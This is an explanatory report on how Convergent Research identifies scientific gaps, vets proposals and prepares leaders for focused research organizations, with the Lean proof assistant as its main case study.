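# How Convergent Research finds and prepares leaders for focused research organizations

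## What a focused research organization is and what Convergent Research does

A focused research organization (FRO) is a temporary, usually nonprofit organization set up to build one tool, dataset or platform that a scientific field lacks. It has a chief executive and a full-time team. Convergent Research, a US nonprofit founded in 2021, starts FROs. Its staff look for missing tools and people who could build them, and help those people write a plan and find donors. Once an FRO is running, Convergent acts as its parent organization. By April 2026 Convergent had launched twelve FROs, in fields from brain mapping to mathematics.

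Each of these organizations needed someone to turn a scientific idea into an engineering plan, hire a team and run it for several years. Graduate schools rarely teach scientists to do this, so Convergent has had to work out how to find and prepare such people. The same problem comes up in AI safety, for projects that have a defined deliverable but nobody to lead them.

Most of the public information about Convergent comes from Convergent, its funders and its partners. That matters little for dates and staff numbers, but more for their account of why other institutions fall short.

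### The definition

When Convergent chose its first projects, it looked for work that a team of 10 to 30 full-time employees could finish in three to seven years for $20–50 million. *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (2025), by Convergent's co-founders Marblestone and Gamick, gives these figures and adds that the result had to make important new experiments possible for other researchers. The original proposal, *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine* (Rodriques and Marblestone, 2020), put the cost at $25–75 million over five to seven years, roughly ten times a typical academic grant and about what a hardware start-up raises to prove a new technology.

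The numbers are probably best read as guidelines. In a late 2025 interview in the Federation of American Scientists' *Team Science needs Teamwork*, Rodriques called five years of up-front funding a good default and said three or seven would be fine if the mission needed it. One of Convergent's two UK organizations started in 2026 with an initial £7 million, well under the usual minimum.

Three other features distinguish an FRO more than its size does. The first is a chief executive with a full-time staff. Rodriques and Marblestone wanted the core team to work only for the FRO, with university scientists as advisers or consultants at most. They argued that academic careers reward individual credit, and that it is hard to focus a team on a single piece of engineering when all its members need their own papers.

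An FRO also has to produce a public good, here meaning a research output that many people can use but that earns too little to attract investors. Examples include an open dataset, free software or a cheaper way of measuring something. FROs can license inventions to companies or spin off start-ups, but according to Convergent Research's *Get involved*, academics and nonprofits can still use an FRO's intellectual property for research for free, whatever its commercial plans.

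Finally, an FRO is meant to be temporary. Rodriques and Marblestone wanted a fixed end-point to stop the mission from drifting and the organization from ageing, and would have allowed renewal only if an extension promised as much impact as the original investment. Convergent asks each FRO to plan from the start where its work will continue afterwards, whether in a permanent foundation, a state-supported body, a company or something in between. An FRO's leader takes a temporary job with neither tenure nor start-up equity.

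### Why other institutions would struggle with the same project

Convergent Research describes FRO projects as too big for an academic lab, more coordinated than a loose consortium and not profitable enough for a start-up. Cultivarium, one of the first two FROs, is an example.

Biologists do most of their genetic engineering in a handful of well-understood microbes, such as the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Many other species have abilities that would be useful in medicine or industry, but to engineer a new species, biologists first have to learn how to grow it and get DNA into its cells. Cultivarium builds methods for doing this across many species. One early product is software that predicts a microbe's growth conditions from its genome.

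A university lab could do this for one microbe but would have trouble doing it for hundreds. In the 2021 Fast Company article *These ‘focused research organizations’ are taking on gaps in scientific discovery*, Marblestone pointed out that a scientist who takes up an unfamiliar organism must wait a long time to publish a good paper and win the next grant. Building a general toolkit also requires engineers paid industry wages and a lot of work that no journal would publish, both of which are hard for university labs to provide.

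A venture-backed start-up can hire the engineers, but its investors want a product within a few years. As Marblestone said in the same article, the sensible course is therefore to stay with the organism that everyone already understands. A start-up that did develop methods for working with new microbes would also have good reason to keep them to itself.

An ARPA programme is closer to an FRO. ARPAs (Advanced Research Projects Agencies) are government bodies, the best known of which is the US defence agency DARPA. A programme manager picks a technical goal and pays separate teams at existing universities and companies to work on parts of it. For Cultivarium's problem, one university might get the growth experiments, another the DNA delivery and a company the software. But these parts depend on each other, since a delivery method is of no use for a microbe that nobody can grow, and each team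 would still answer to its own employer. The difference from an FRO is one of degree, though. Rodriques and Marblestone thought that some FROs could grow out of DARPA-like programmes, and ARPA-E, the US energy agency of this type, is one of Convergent's funders.

National laboratories have equipment, permanent engineers and experience with expensive projects. But according to Convergent, they are slow and hard for outsiders to work through, since a small team with a good idea would first have to get a large bureaucracy to act. Rodriques and Marblestone noted that US national laboratories already housed five centres resembling FROs, each with $25 million a year for quantum technology. Creating those centres had taken an act of Congress. So a national laboratory could probably house something like Cultivarium, but Cultivarium's founders could not easily have started it there.

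These arguments are all reasoning about incentives by people who invented or promote FROs. Nobody seems to have given the same project and budget to an FRO and a university centre and compared the results. The claims are also fairly modest. Marblestone and Gamick think most science does not need an FRO, and Rodriques, in the interview with the Federation of American Scientists, described the model as still an experiment. He also pointed out that there are many kinds of private research lab. FutureHouse, which he co-founded, does not follow the FRO model closely.

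### Where the idea came from

Marblestone joined the MIT lab of the neuroscientist Ed Boyden as a research scientist in 2014. There he talked with two doctoral students, Sam Rodriques and Andrew Payne, about how to measure and map brains on a large scale. According to MIT (2025), the group tried to start big brain-mapping projects and became convinced that hardly anyone supported medium-sized engineering teams to build scientific infrastructure. Rodriques argued for a new kind of organization in the last chapter of his 2019 thesis.

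At that point the idea still came from only one field. In 2020 Marblestone took up a fellowship at the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organization in Washington, and interviewed scientists in dozens of other fields. He worked with Tom Kalil, a former US deputy director for technology and innovation, and they found the same gap in many fields. That September, Rodriques and Marblestone published their proposal, asking the next US administration for 16 FROs over four years at a total cost of about $1 billion.

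Private donors acted first. In October 2021 Schmidt Futures (2021), the philanthropic venture of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, announced Convergent Research as the first initiative of its new network. Marblestone, who already held a Schmidt Futures fellowship, founded Convergent with Anastasia Gamick, and MIT lists Kalil among those who launched it. The announcement named two FROs, Cultivarium and E11 Bio. E11 Bio develops tools for mapping how brains are wired and says it launched in 2022. Payne leads it, so at least one of the first leaders had taken part in the conversations that produced the idea. Convergent has since had to search well beyond that group for leaders.

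No government funding on the scale of the 2020 proposal was in prospect until late 2025, when the US National Science Foundation announced Tech Labs, a plan worth up to $1 billion for independent research organizations much like FROs. Convergent announced on November 2, 2026 that Marblestone would step down as chief executive on December 1 and become an adviser, according to Convergent Research's *A mission control for frontier technology*.

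### What Convergent does for an FRO

Before a focused research organization launches, Convergent's staff survey scientific fields for missing capabilities, collect ideas from researchers, and help the more promising teams develop a full proposal. They also introduce those teams to potential funders.

Convergent Research says it does not fund focused research organizations (FROs) directly but tries to match founding teams with donors in its network. A donor can give through Convergent, but each project still needs a donor who wants to fund it, usually one prepared to commit $10 million or more. A prospective leader with a good plan and Convergent's support may therefore still be unable to start an FRO.

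After an FRO launches, Convergent becomes what Marblestone and Gamick call "mission control". It provides some human resources functions centrally, deals with funders on the FRO's behalf, helps pass technology on to users, and finds vetted suppliers and outside experts. It also arranges mentoring from board members and the leaders of other FROs. With these services, a scientist who has never run a company doesn't have to build every office function from scratch.

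Convergent also has authority over its FROs, which it describes as subsidiaries, and its people sit on their boards. The biographical page *Anastasia Gamick* lists her as a board member of the Convergent FROs Cultivarium, Forest Neurotech, EvE Bio, Dragonfly and [C]Worthy. Through these board seats, Convergent can hold a team to its most important milestones or help it argue for a change of course. It also guides changes to the executive team, so a chief executive in difficulty has to deal with Convergent as both an overseer and a source of help.

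Founders can start an FRO without Convergent's help. Bind Research, a British FRO that works on proteins that are hard to target with drugs, started outside Convergent with support from a UK government programme. As of 2025, Marblestone and Gamick knew of no organization other than Convergent dedicated to creating FROs.

### How many FROs, and how much money

Convergent Research's own counts of FROs vary by date and page. The firmest count comes from *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (April 2026), published by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research. It reports twelve FROs, ten in the United States and two new ones in Britain, Meridial and Echo Labs. Convergent Research's *About us* still said "almost a dozen" in August 2026. All twelve were launched as FROs, but a few have since become new nonprofits. Convergent Research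 lists the ten American organizations as follows.

| FRO | What it works on |
|---|---|
| [C]Worthy | Open-source tools for judging ocean-based carbon removal |
| CHI-FRO | Standard computer models of the human mind |
| Cultivarium | Methods for using little-studied microbes |
| Dragonfly | Astronomy of the cosmic web, the large-scale structure of the universe |
| E11 Bio | Cheaper mapping of brain wiring |
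| EvE Bio | A map of which drugs act on which targets in the body |
| Forest Neurotech | Ultrasound devices that interface with the brain |
| Imprint | Reading immune memory to find hidden causes of chronic disease |
| Lean FRO | Software for writing and checking mathematical proofs |
| Parallel Squared Technology Institute | Faster large-scale analysis of proteins |

Convergent Research reported more than $300 million for ten projects in October 2025. By December 2025 the total was almost $400 million, from more than 30 individuals and institutions, and it was unchanged in August 2026. Divided among ten or twelve organizations, $400 million is $33 million to $40 million each, which fits the stated range. The true average is probably somewhat lower, because the earlier total also covered finding and incubating projects. The totals are money Convergent has "secured", and it does not publish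 the FROs' spending alongside them.

### From a problem to an organization

Convergent admits that the creation of an FRO is often a matter of chance and can start out quite exploratory. A founder may arrive with a finished idea, or Convergent may find the gap first and the founder later. The usual order is roughly this:

1. Convergent's staff identify a gap, through their own surveys of a field or through an idea that a researcher submits.
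2. They review a proposal of a few pages, consult experts, and judge whether the problem really needs a new organization.
3. They look for a funder with an interest in the idea.
4. The founding team writes a full technical proposal, with milestones and a plan for getting the results into use, and outside experts criticize it.
5. A main donor or agency commits the money, and the founders hire a team and begin work.

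## How Convergent finds problems that need a new organization

Convergent's staff start by looking for gaps, meaning missing capabilities that hold back a whole field of research. Most gaps do not call for an FRO. A gap is an FRO-shaped problem only if closing it would take a coordinated engineering team a few years and no university lab, company, start-up or government body is in a position to do it. So Convergent has to get scientists to describe what their fields lack, and then rule out the gaps that someone else could close.

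### Asking scientists what is missing

A scientist with an idea for a $30 million tool has little reason to write it down, because they have experiments to run and papers to finish, and normally nobody is offering money on that scale. Marblestone and Gamick found that it often made no sense for researchers to work out such ideas unless someone approached them with a credible opportunity. Convergent's staff therefore question scientists directly and talk to possible funders at the same time.

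Convergent Research asks scientists about their entire field, for example what tool would unblock it or what open dataset would transform it. In Patel's podcast interview *Adam Marblestone*, Marblestone recalled that some scientists just described what their next graduate student would do. Others described infrastructure that no combination of students, friendly labs and ordinary grants could get them. He compared such infrastructure to the Hubble Space Telescope. Putting a large mirror into orbit was not itself a discovery in astronomy, but it helped every astronomer. Convergent is looking for smaller projects of this kind.

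Michael Nielsen and Kanjun Qiu, who study how science works as an institution, described Convergent's work as drawing out "intellectual dark matter", or ideas that would otherwise stay hidden. Convergent also adopted their detector-and-predictor model, which Marblestone and Gamick explain only briefly. Detection seems to consist of the interviews, workshops and open calls that bring ideas to the surface. Prediction means judging, before anyone builds an idea, who would use the result, how it would reach them, and whether an existing institution could do the work anyway. Prediction is probably harder, because it takes years to find out whether a judgement was right. Convergent has launched only twelve FROs, most of them still running, so it has had few chances to compare its predictions with what happened.

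Convergent uses a "tech tree" to judge which gaps matter most. Many strategy games have one, a branching diagram that shows which simple technologies players need before they can develop complicated ones. In Marblestone and Gamick's version, medicines, devices and other products are at the tips of the branches, and the capabilities on which many of them depend form the trunk. Their example is DNA sequencing. The cost of sequencing a million DNA letters fell from more than $5,000 to less than a penny over two decades. Researchers now use cheap sequencing to tailor medical treatment, identify species from samples of air or water, and chart which genes are active in which cells. The people who developed the technology did not foresee many of these uses.

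Convergent therefore prefers work near the trunk, even when it is unglamorous. Nobody can count unforeseen uses in advance, so the best available sign is probably that several existing lines of research already need the same thing.

### Roadmapping

Convergent's staff can learn from interviews that neuroscientists would like a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain. The staff use roadmapping to find out whether anyone could make one and what it would cost. The result is usually a document that states a technical goal, its constraints and the possible routes to it. *A Beginner's Guide to Scientific Roadmapping* (Marblestone, 2025) explains how to produce one.

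Convergent often starts with a workshop, because scientists seldom discuss what is holding back their field as a whole. Marblestone recommends inviting experts who know the physical limits of a subject but are frustrated by the obstacles around them, and balancing them with newcomers who have not yet absorbed the field's assumptions. Journal reviewers tend to discourage speculation, and scientists are generally practised at explaining why an idea will fail, so a few participants open with deliberately risky talks to show the others that speculation is welcome.

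Someone who can work across the disciplines then leads the writing by dividing the problem into parts, giving each participant the parts they know best and combining the results. This also lets Convergent see how a possible future leader works. Marblestone wants the group to find specific ways past the obstacle, not to reach a consensus. These should include some that no single participant could have described or would entirely believe in.

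According to Convergent Research, about $60,000 pays for a workshop and a white paper, a document setting out ideas for FROs in one area. That is at most 0.3% of the cost of a typical FRO, so Convergent can afford to explore many areas that never produce one. It also looks for problems through fellowships and white-paper competitions. In 2023 it published a roadmap for diagnosing infections by sequencing all the genetic material in a patient's sample, and in 2024 it published a workshop report on solid-state sources of far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that can kill airborne germs. None of its ten American FROs works mainly on either topic.

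#### Choosing a goal

Marblestone looks for goals that almost everyone in a field would value but whose near-term feasibility is disputed. An ordinary project can probably reach a goal that everyone agrees is feasible, and there is no reason to pursue one that hardly anyone would value.

The goal also has to be precise. A group "working on Alzheimer's" would go in too many directions, whereas the goal of mapping every connection in a mouse brain for a large but reasonable sum is specific enough for people to start calculating.

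#### Why quantitative limits matter

Marblestone particularly likes roadmaps that take something seemingly impossible and show that it is "just very very hard in a finite number of specific ways". These roadmaps identify the physical or engineering limits on each route and examine whether each limit is fundamental or can be worked around. This replaces a vague sense that something can't be done with a list of problems that people can work on.

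The figures Marblestone gave Patel for brain mapping show how this helps. He cited a Wellcome Trust report that put the cost of the first complete mouse wiring diagram at several billion dollars. E11 Bio and others are trying to reduce that to the low tens of millions. A human brain is about 1,000 times bigger, so if mapping a mouse brain cost $20 million and the cost rose in proportion to size, mapping a human brain would cost about $20 billion. Even after a hundredfold cost reduction, a full human map would be too expensive for most funders. Marblestone would like to map a whole mouse brain but, in humans, only the regions he thinks control basic drives. The same reasoning explains why E11 started by developing cheaper technology instead of mapping a brain with existing methods.

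This approach works best where physics sets the limits. Marblestone says it would have been hard to write a technical roadmap for human-level play at Atari games or Go before AI systems achieved it, because nobody knew what a solution would require.

#### Types of roadmap

Marblestone's guide covers six formats, and he says that authors can combine them.

| Format | What the authors try to work out |
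|---|---|
| Landscape analysis | Who is working on a problem, what they assume, and what nobody is doing |
| Technical roadmap | Every plausible route to a measurable goal, and what limits each one |
| Pipeline analysis | Where a process with many stages, such as drug development, loses time, money or output |
| Opportunity analysis | How much an additional grant or investment would achieve |
| Agenda-setting manifesto | What coordinated programme could deliver an ambitious new capability |
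| Vision paper | What new concepts could open up a little-explored field |

The landscape analysis and the technical roadmap look most useful for deciding whether to start an FRO. The landscape analysis helps to establish whether anyone else is doing the work, and the technical roadmap helps to establish whether a team could do it. Marblestone counts a 2018 paper by Harrison Specht and Nikolai Slavov as a technical roadmap. The paper set out ways to increase the sensitivity and speed of measuring proteins in single cells by orders of magnitude, and it led to the founding of the Parallel Squared Technology Institute, one of Convergent's FROs.

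He also traces the Human Genome Project to a series of meetings at Cold Spring Harbor in the 1980s, and the US BRAIN Initiative to a gathering in 2011. These are famous successes, so we can't learn from them how many roadmaps led to nothing.

### The Gap Map

On April 15, 2025, Convergent published much of what it had learned as a free online database, the *Fundamental Development Gap Map v1.0*. "Fundamental development" is Convergent's name for work, such as building an instrument a whole field could use, that is neither ordinary research nor product development.

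The database covers 20 scientific fields and draws on hundreds of conversations with scientists, technologists and people who build organizations. It lists gaps in each field and, for each gap, one or more foundational capabilities, meaning tools, datasets or methods that could help close it. It includes well over 200 capabilities, and Marblestone told Patel that there were a few hundred. He thinks "capabilities map" would be a more accurate name for the database.

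A short entry, Convergent Research's *Fragile Supply Chains and Lack of Backup for Critical Infrastructure*, looks like this, with the descriptions lightly reworded:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Field | Biosecurity |
| Gap | Fragile Supply Chains and Lack of Backup for Critical Infrastructure |
| Description | Many critical supply chains and infrastructure systems break easily and have no strong backup, so society is vulnerable |
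| Foundational capability | Civilization Reboot Toolkit: a comprehensive set of tools for restarting essential infrastructure and getting society working again after a widespread failure |
| Foundational capability | Optimize Circular and Robust Supply Chains: the use of circular-economy principles and better design to make supply chains more resilient and sustainable |

Users can then look up resources for each capability. Convergent Research sorts these into organizations already working on the capability, funding programmes, scientific literature, roadmaps, white papers and other ideas, early technologies that need more development, and individuals. The individuals are researchers, engineers and others who are trying to launch a project or arguing for one. A funder who wants to close a gap can therefore find people as well as a description of the problem, and those people are obvious candidates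 to lead an FRO.

An entry is still far from a plan. The one above has no budget, no milestones and no account of who would use a reboot toolkit. Entries also vary widely. Convergent Research's *Translational Gaps in Development Economics* has six capabilities, including trials of a basic income and longer follow-up of participants in earlier studies. Elsewhere, the list includes mining the Moon, progressive taxes on revenue from AI, and experiments on low-energy nuclear reactions that Convergent itself describes as highly speculative. FROs such as Cultivarium and EvE Bio are already building some of the capabilities.

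Convergent says the map is neither comprehensive nor in order of priority. Its entries are best treated as leads, most of which would need a roadmap before anyone could tell whether they suit an FRO.

### Testing whether a problem needs an FRO

Convergent's criteria are spread across its advice to applicants and Marblestone and Gamick's account of its work. Together they come to roughly six conditions:

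1. Many researchers lack the capability, and having it would let them do important new work.
2. A team can define the result and produce it within an FRO's usual budget and lifetime.
3. The work needs close coordination among full-time specialists.
4. The result is a public good.
5. No existing institution could do the project without severely cutting it down or changing its purpose.
6. Specific researchers would use the result, and there is a realistic way of getting it to them.

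Convergent also screens proposals for risks to society, and a problem that passes still needs a founder and a funder.

Convergent Research describes four common kinds of proposal that come close but fail. In the simplest, a lab asks for money to do more of what it already does. For example, a lab that studies one bacterium might want $20 million to study it faster. The research may well be worth funding, but the lab can already do it, so setting up a new nonprofit would gain nothing. A new nonprofit might make sense if the project needed a dozen software engineers, or years of testing that would never produce a paper.

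Other applicants want to put 20 of the best researchers in one building and let them follow their own ideas. That might produce excellent science, but the researchers wouldn't be working toward a shared result, so a chief executive would have little to coordinate and no particular reason to hire people whose skills fit together.

Some proposals are really for start-ups that want donated money. Convergent advises these applicants to start a company, because there is far more venture capital than philanthropic money for science. The decision is harder when a company could build the tool but would then have to restrict access to it. Convergent would consider an FRO if commercial funding would "severely" alter the mission, though people can reasonably disagree about what counts as severe.

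The last near-miss is trying to solve the biggest problem in a field directly. It is less obvious than the others, since donors often want to solve big problems. In mathematics, it would mean setting up an organization to prove one famous conjecture. The proof might teach mathematicians a lot, but a better way of checking proofs would help with thousands of other theorems too. Convergent objects only that solving the biggest problem doesn't always speed up the field most. An FRO can still work on an obstacle to solving a big problem. E11 Bio, for example, is trying to make brain maps cheap enough for other people to use in finding out how the brain works, rather than trying to explain it itself.

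The condition about existing institutions is the hardest of the six to check, because it depends on a guess about what a university or company would otherwise do. Applicants and Convergent, which exists to launch FROs, both have an interest in concluding that nobody else could do the project. But Convergent warns applicants in its published advice that FROs take a lot of work to finance and run, and that most projects that could be done elsewhere should be.

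### An example: Lean

Marblestone, who came from neuroscience, told Patel he had thought that mathematicians only needed whiteboards. But he and Gamick had a hunch that a tool for mathematics would have wide effects, because so much other science depends on the subject. They came across Lean early in their roadmapping.

Lean is a proof assistant. A mathematician writes a proof as computer code, a process called formalization, and Lean checks that every step follows logically from the assumptions and earlier results. A proof assistant can check the proof that the square root of two is irrational, for example, which Asterisk's *Automating Math* points out is beyond a calculator that can confirm 2 + 2 = 4.

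The gap was one of trust. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that no mathematician can personally check every result that new work depends on, so people tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust. With Lean, they can safely use a stranger's proof, and they can divide a large proof among many contributors without checking each contribution by hand.

#### From hunch to organization

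Leonardo de Moura released Lean in 2013. For several years after 2015, the only other person adding code was Sebastian Ullrich, who had started as a visiting master's student. Use of Lean still grew. In the summer of 2021 volunteers used it to check a difficult new proof by Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, and *Nature* covered the result. Convergent contacted de Moura and Ullrich that autumn, and in July 2023 they founded the Lean FRO.

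Lean meets most of the conditions easily. It already had thousands of users, the software was open source, and the next steps were largely engineering to make it faster, easier to use and better documented. It is less clear whether another institution could have done the work. Lean had been developed partly at Microsoft, and only a week before Convergent got in touch, a donor had given Carnegie Mellon University $20 million for a centre focused on Lean. De Moura says that Lean had been a research project, with a graduate student and papers to write, while its growing community had come to expect a proper product. He told the Simons Foundation that the project would have been impossible to run without the FRO's funding. Since money for Lean in general was already available, the case for an FRO was mostly about who would do the engineering.

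Lean FRO's early funding included $5 million from Simons Foundation International. In July 2025, Alex Gerko gave it another $5 million and gave the same amount to a separate initiative for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of formalized mathematics. Lean FRO reports that it received its largest donation ever from Amazon in July 2026. Convergent Research's *Lean FRO* describes a five-year mission, which would end in 2028. The plan is for a permanent nonprofit foundation to take over, as happened with the Linux operating system and the Rust programming language.

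#### Checking proofs written by AI

Lean became much more important once AI systems started to write proofs. An AI system can produce a long, convincing argument that contains a mistake, and a human expert may need weeks to find it. Lean can reject the faulty step automatically. Developers can also use Lean to train AI systems by having them try many proofs and rewarding the ones that pass.

In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Two years later, AI systems were using Lean for research. In August 2026, Anthropic announced new results related to the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, and their proofs were formalized in Lean. In September, it announced a Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. The same month, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra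 helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, and this proof was also formalized in Lean.

The volume of such work has changed what Lean's developers do. A major aim of Lean FRO's plan for September 2026 to February 2027 is to make independent checking routine. Lean relies on a small core program called the kernel to check proofs, and a bug there could let a false proof through. The team is therefore adding simple commands that let any user recheck a proof with several separately written kernels. It is also expanding Palomar, a public registry that records exactly which statement Lean has checked and what the proof depends on. In another Lean FRO project, *Tau Ceti*, mathematicians choose the goals while AI systems write all the proofs.

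Lean can't determine whether a theorem is interesting or whether its formal statement captures what its author meant. The second limitation is a particular problem for software, where engineers may want a proof that a program is secure but have never written down precisely what "secure" means. Marblestone told Patel that Convergent was incubating a possible FRO on this problem, so work on one gap has already helped expose another.

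#### How much credit the search deserves

Marblestone and Gamick present Lean as a successful hunch, and their search did take them well outside their own fields. But Lean was already known. By November 2021 its online community had more than 5,000 members, and it had just been in *Nature*. Convergent noticed that Lean needed a different kind of organization. It did so more than three years before the Gap Map came out, so the case is evidence more about the staff's judgement than about the database.

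Lean's usefulness for AI seems to have been partly luck. Marblestone and Gamick describe Lean first as a way for mathematicians to trust one another's proofs, and say that it "turned out" to be key for AI. That fits the argument for working near the trunk of the tech tree, where a tool's later uses are hard to foresee. It's hard to say how much of the success is due to the FRO, because AI developers might have used Lean anyway, or chosen another proof assistant, such as Coq or Isabelle. Convergent also picked this example itself, so it may not be typical.

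### How complete the search is

From their early roadmapping, Marblestone and Gamick estimate that perhaps 100 to 200 missing capabilities would suit an FRO. At $20–50 million each, addressing them all would cost $2–10 billion. Convergent's twelve FROs would be 6–12% of the estimated number.

In his interview with Patel, Marblestone gave a similar figure for the whole Gap Map, saying that a few hundred projects, each the size of an early investment in a technology start-up, would cost only a few billion dollars in total. At the usual price of an FRO, 300 projects would cost $6–15 billion, but a large government could afford either amount.

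The count is rough because it depends on how finely one divides the problems. The Gap Map has one entry for a nasal spray that protects against respiratory infections and one for a toolkit to restart civilization. Gaps can also disappear. Lean's users have often asked for a debugger, a tool for finding faults in code, but in its latest plan Lean FRO decided not to build one for now, because AI agents are making debuggers less valuable every month. Lean FRO also now plans six months ahead instead of a year, and a list of gaps from April 2025 may go out of date just as quickly.

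A more basic objection is that a map made from interviews depends on who was interviewed. There is some evidence for this. Convergent Research says that its first FROs were mostly in biology because its staff knew biology. The 38 outside contributors it thanks for help with the Gap Map include several people Marblestone would be expected to know: George Church, who supervised his doctorate; Tom Kalil, who helped launch Convergent; Nielsen, whose ideas shaped the search; and Slavov, whose paper led to one of the FROs. Still, the hundreds of conversations must have reached well beyond these contributors.

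Marblestone's advice to invite frustrated and imaginative experts probably adds to the bias. Such people are good at thinking of missing tools, but they may also be more likely than their colleagues to see a large engineering project as the answer.

Funders also influence the search. A donor can pay for a workshop in an area that interests them, or promise in advance to support an FRO there. In Britain, according to Convergent Research's *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA as an Activation Partner*, staff were to look for bottlenecks within areas that ARIA had already chosen. Funders' involvement makes a good idea more likely to get funded, but a field without an interested funder may get less attention.

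To counter these biases, Convergent accepts ideas from anyone at any time and invites the public to add to the map. Its search has also turned up projects far from its founders' expertise, including Lean and some unexplored types of telescope. These examples show that the search can reach beyond the original network, but not how much it still misses. To estimate that, a second group with different contacts could survey one of the 20 fields without looking at the map. If the two lists were nearly the same, Convergent would have good reason to think it had found most of the gaps in that field. If they had little in common, the true total could be much larger than 200.

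## How a candidate's idea becomes a funded plan

A gap becomes an FRO only if someone plans how to close it and a donor funds the plan. At Convergent Research, a candidate starts by writing a few pages. Only candidates whose idea looks both suitable and fundable go on to incubation, where they write the full proposal with Convergent's help.

### From a few pages to a full proposal

Some candidates submit an idea through Convergent's online form, and Convergent approaches others. Convergent promises not to show submitted ideas to outsiders without permission, but it asks applicants to leave out any confidential invention for which they have not filed a patent.

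Staff judge these short proposals in broad terms. They consult experts in the field and ask applicants follow-up questions, so applicants can improve an unclear idea before Convergent decides.

In an interview for the Federation of American Scientists' *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, Marblestone advised founders to be as concrete as possible about what they will build, why it will be far better than what exists, and how it will come into wide use. He warned them against offering to solve a general area, investigate a question or form a strong collaboration. For instance, a team could replace a proposal to "study how drugs affect proteins", which has no clear end point, with one to measure how 1,000 named drugs act on 500 named proteins and publish all the results. A chief executive could then plan the work, and a donor could check whether it had been done.

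When an idea seems suitable, Convergent checks whether a funder in its network might be interested. It does not need a commitment yet, but if no funder shows enough interest, it does not incubate the project, however good the idea or the candidate.

During incubation, the founding team defines its milestones and explains how it will pass on the results, for example by releasing data, distributing materials to labs or starting a company. Outside experts criticize the draft plan and help improve it. Much of their review concerns how researchers would use the results. The founders of the drug project above would probably have to say which experiments the data would make possible and who would run them. Marblestone and Gamick say that Convergent presses teams to work out how small their budgets can be. Founders therefore practise setting targets, costing the work and defending both to people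 who know the field before they take the job.

Marblestone told the Federation of American Scientists that outside reviewers had examined all of Convergent's FROs extensively, but he does not want a committee to design an FRO. He thinks the value of peer review depends on what the organizers do with the comments and on whether the reviewers understand such ambitious projects. In an ordinary grant competition, reviewers' scores strongly influence who gets the money. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, argues in *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs* that such reviewers tend to favour safe proposals that resemble earlier work. If Convergent treats reviews as advice, it can keep an unusual idea that some reviewers dislike. But this also gives its staff and donors a lot of discretion, and outsiders can't easily see how they use it.

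Convergent does not appear to publish how many ideas reach each stage, or how many teams finish a full proposal but don't get funded.

### Screening for risks to society

Convergent also asks experts about specific risks that a project might create. It has launched twelve FROs and refused to incubate three or four others because of such risks, for example because a project could do too much harm alongside its benefits. Convergent has not named the rejected projects or said what the dangers were. This may be sensible if the ideas really were dangerous, but it means outsiders can't judge whether the screening is strict enough.

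It makes sense to assess a project's risks before incubation. An FRO aims to get a powerful tool to as many people as possible, and nobody can take back a method or dataset after its release. Before incubation, stopping a project takes only a few conversations. A year later, the founders may have left their jobs and a donor may have promised $30 million, so everyone would have a reason to decide that the risk was acceptable.

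The US National Science Foundation (NSF) leaves more of this work to applicants in its new funding programme, X-Labs. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF X-Labs Initiative*, teams that want to design proteins or genomes must describe their approach to biosafety and biosecurity, assess whether their work could make an organism more dangerous, and plan how to limit unintended consequences. Applicants know their own technology best, but they also have the most to lose from an honest assessment. Convergent partly avoids that conflict by using outside experts, although it has its own interest in launching FROs.

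### Roadmapping as a trial for leaders

Convergent can also get to know a possible leader before there is a proposal. It hires research fellows to study what a field lacks, and it supports people who run workshops or write white papers. The stated purpose of this work is to find gaps, but it also lets Convergent see how a person handles some of a chief executive's tasks.

Someone who organizes a workshop on measuring proteins has to persuade busy experts to come, including some who disagree with each other, and keep the discussion on one goal. Afterwards they have to get written contributions from people who don't work for them, settle contradictions and produce a document that a donor outside the field can understand. If they can't do this with 20 people over a few months, they would probably have trouble leading an FRO. A workshop and white paper let Convergent find that out for about $60,000.

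The work prepares people as well as testing them. By the end, the organizer knows the main technical obstacles, has met possible employees and advisers, and has heard the strongest objections, all of which is useful for a full proposal.

Marblestone followed this course himself. He interviewed scientists about what their fields lacked, and a year later he was running Convergent. Specht and Slavov's roadmap also led to an FRO, the Parallel Squared Technology Institute, but the roadmap predates Convergent, so Convergent can't take credit for the trial. A roadmap that leads to no FRO isn't necessarily a failure, because it may show that a company or government agency should do the work.

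Organizing a workshop doesn't involve much of a founder's job, such as dismissing people, managing a payroll or abandoning a year's work because an experiment failed. Marblestone and Gamick report that some founders have struggled with fast decisions and growing teams, and writing a white paper would reveal little about how a candidate would handle either.

For $1 million or more, a donor can fund a more realistic trial, in which a team of potential founders works full time on the riskiest technical questions while developing its proposal. The founders have to spend money and get results, and they find out whether they can work together. This costs at least 16 times as much as a workshop with a white paper, so Convergent can offer it to far fewer people.

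### Do scientists need an offer of money first?

Convergent puts in this effort because it believes scientists rarely sketch projects of this size without a credible offer of money. Marblestone said more strongly in the Hertz Foundation's *Science Philanthropy* (2023) that researchers "can't spend the time to develop the proposal" if they don't expect funding. He and Rodriques had both held the Hertz Fellowship, a US award for promising young scientists, and when they asked other fellows, they found the same frustration in several fields. But these fellows were ambitious people from the pair's own network, so they were probably more likely than most scientists to feel held back by small grants.

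Megan Blewett, a Convergent board member, had a different explanation. She found that academics were so used to small grants and teams that most could hardly imagine what they would do with an FRO's budget. A donor can announce some money and wait for proposals if scientists lack only time and incentives, but if they can't picture a project on this scale, they also need workshops, examples and help from people who have run large engineering teams.

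Some evidence suggests that the offer of funding brings out ideas. Convergent's ARIA-funded open call in Britain attracted nearly 100 applications. In the United States, an organization can lead only two proposals for each X-Labs topic, so the University of Colorado Boulder holds internal competitions. It also asked its researchers for two or three sentences on a topic that NSF had previewed but not yet opened. Without NSF's offer, the university would have had little reason to seek these ideas. Neither example shows how many applicants already had an idea and were waiting for somewhere to send it.

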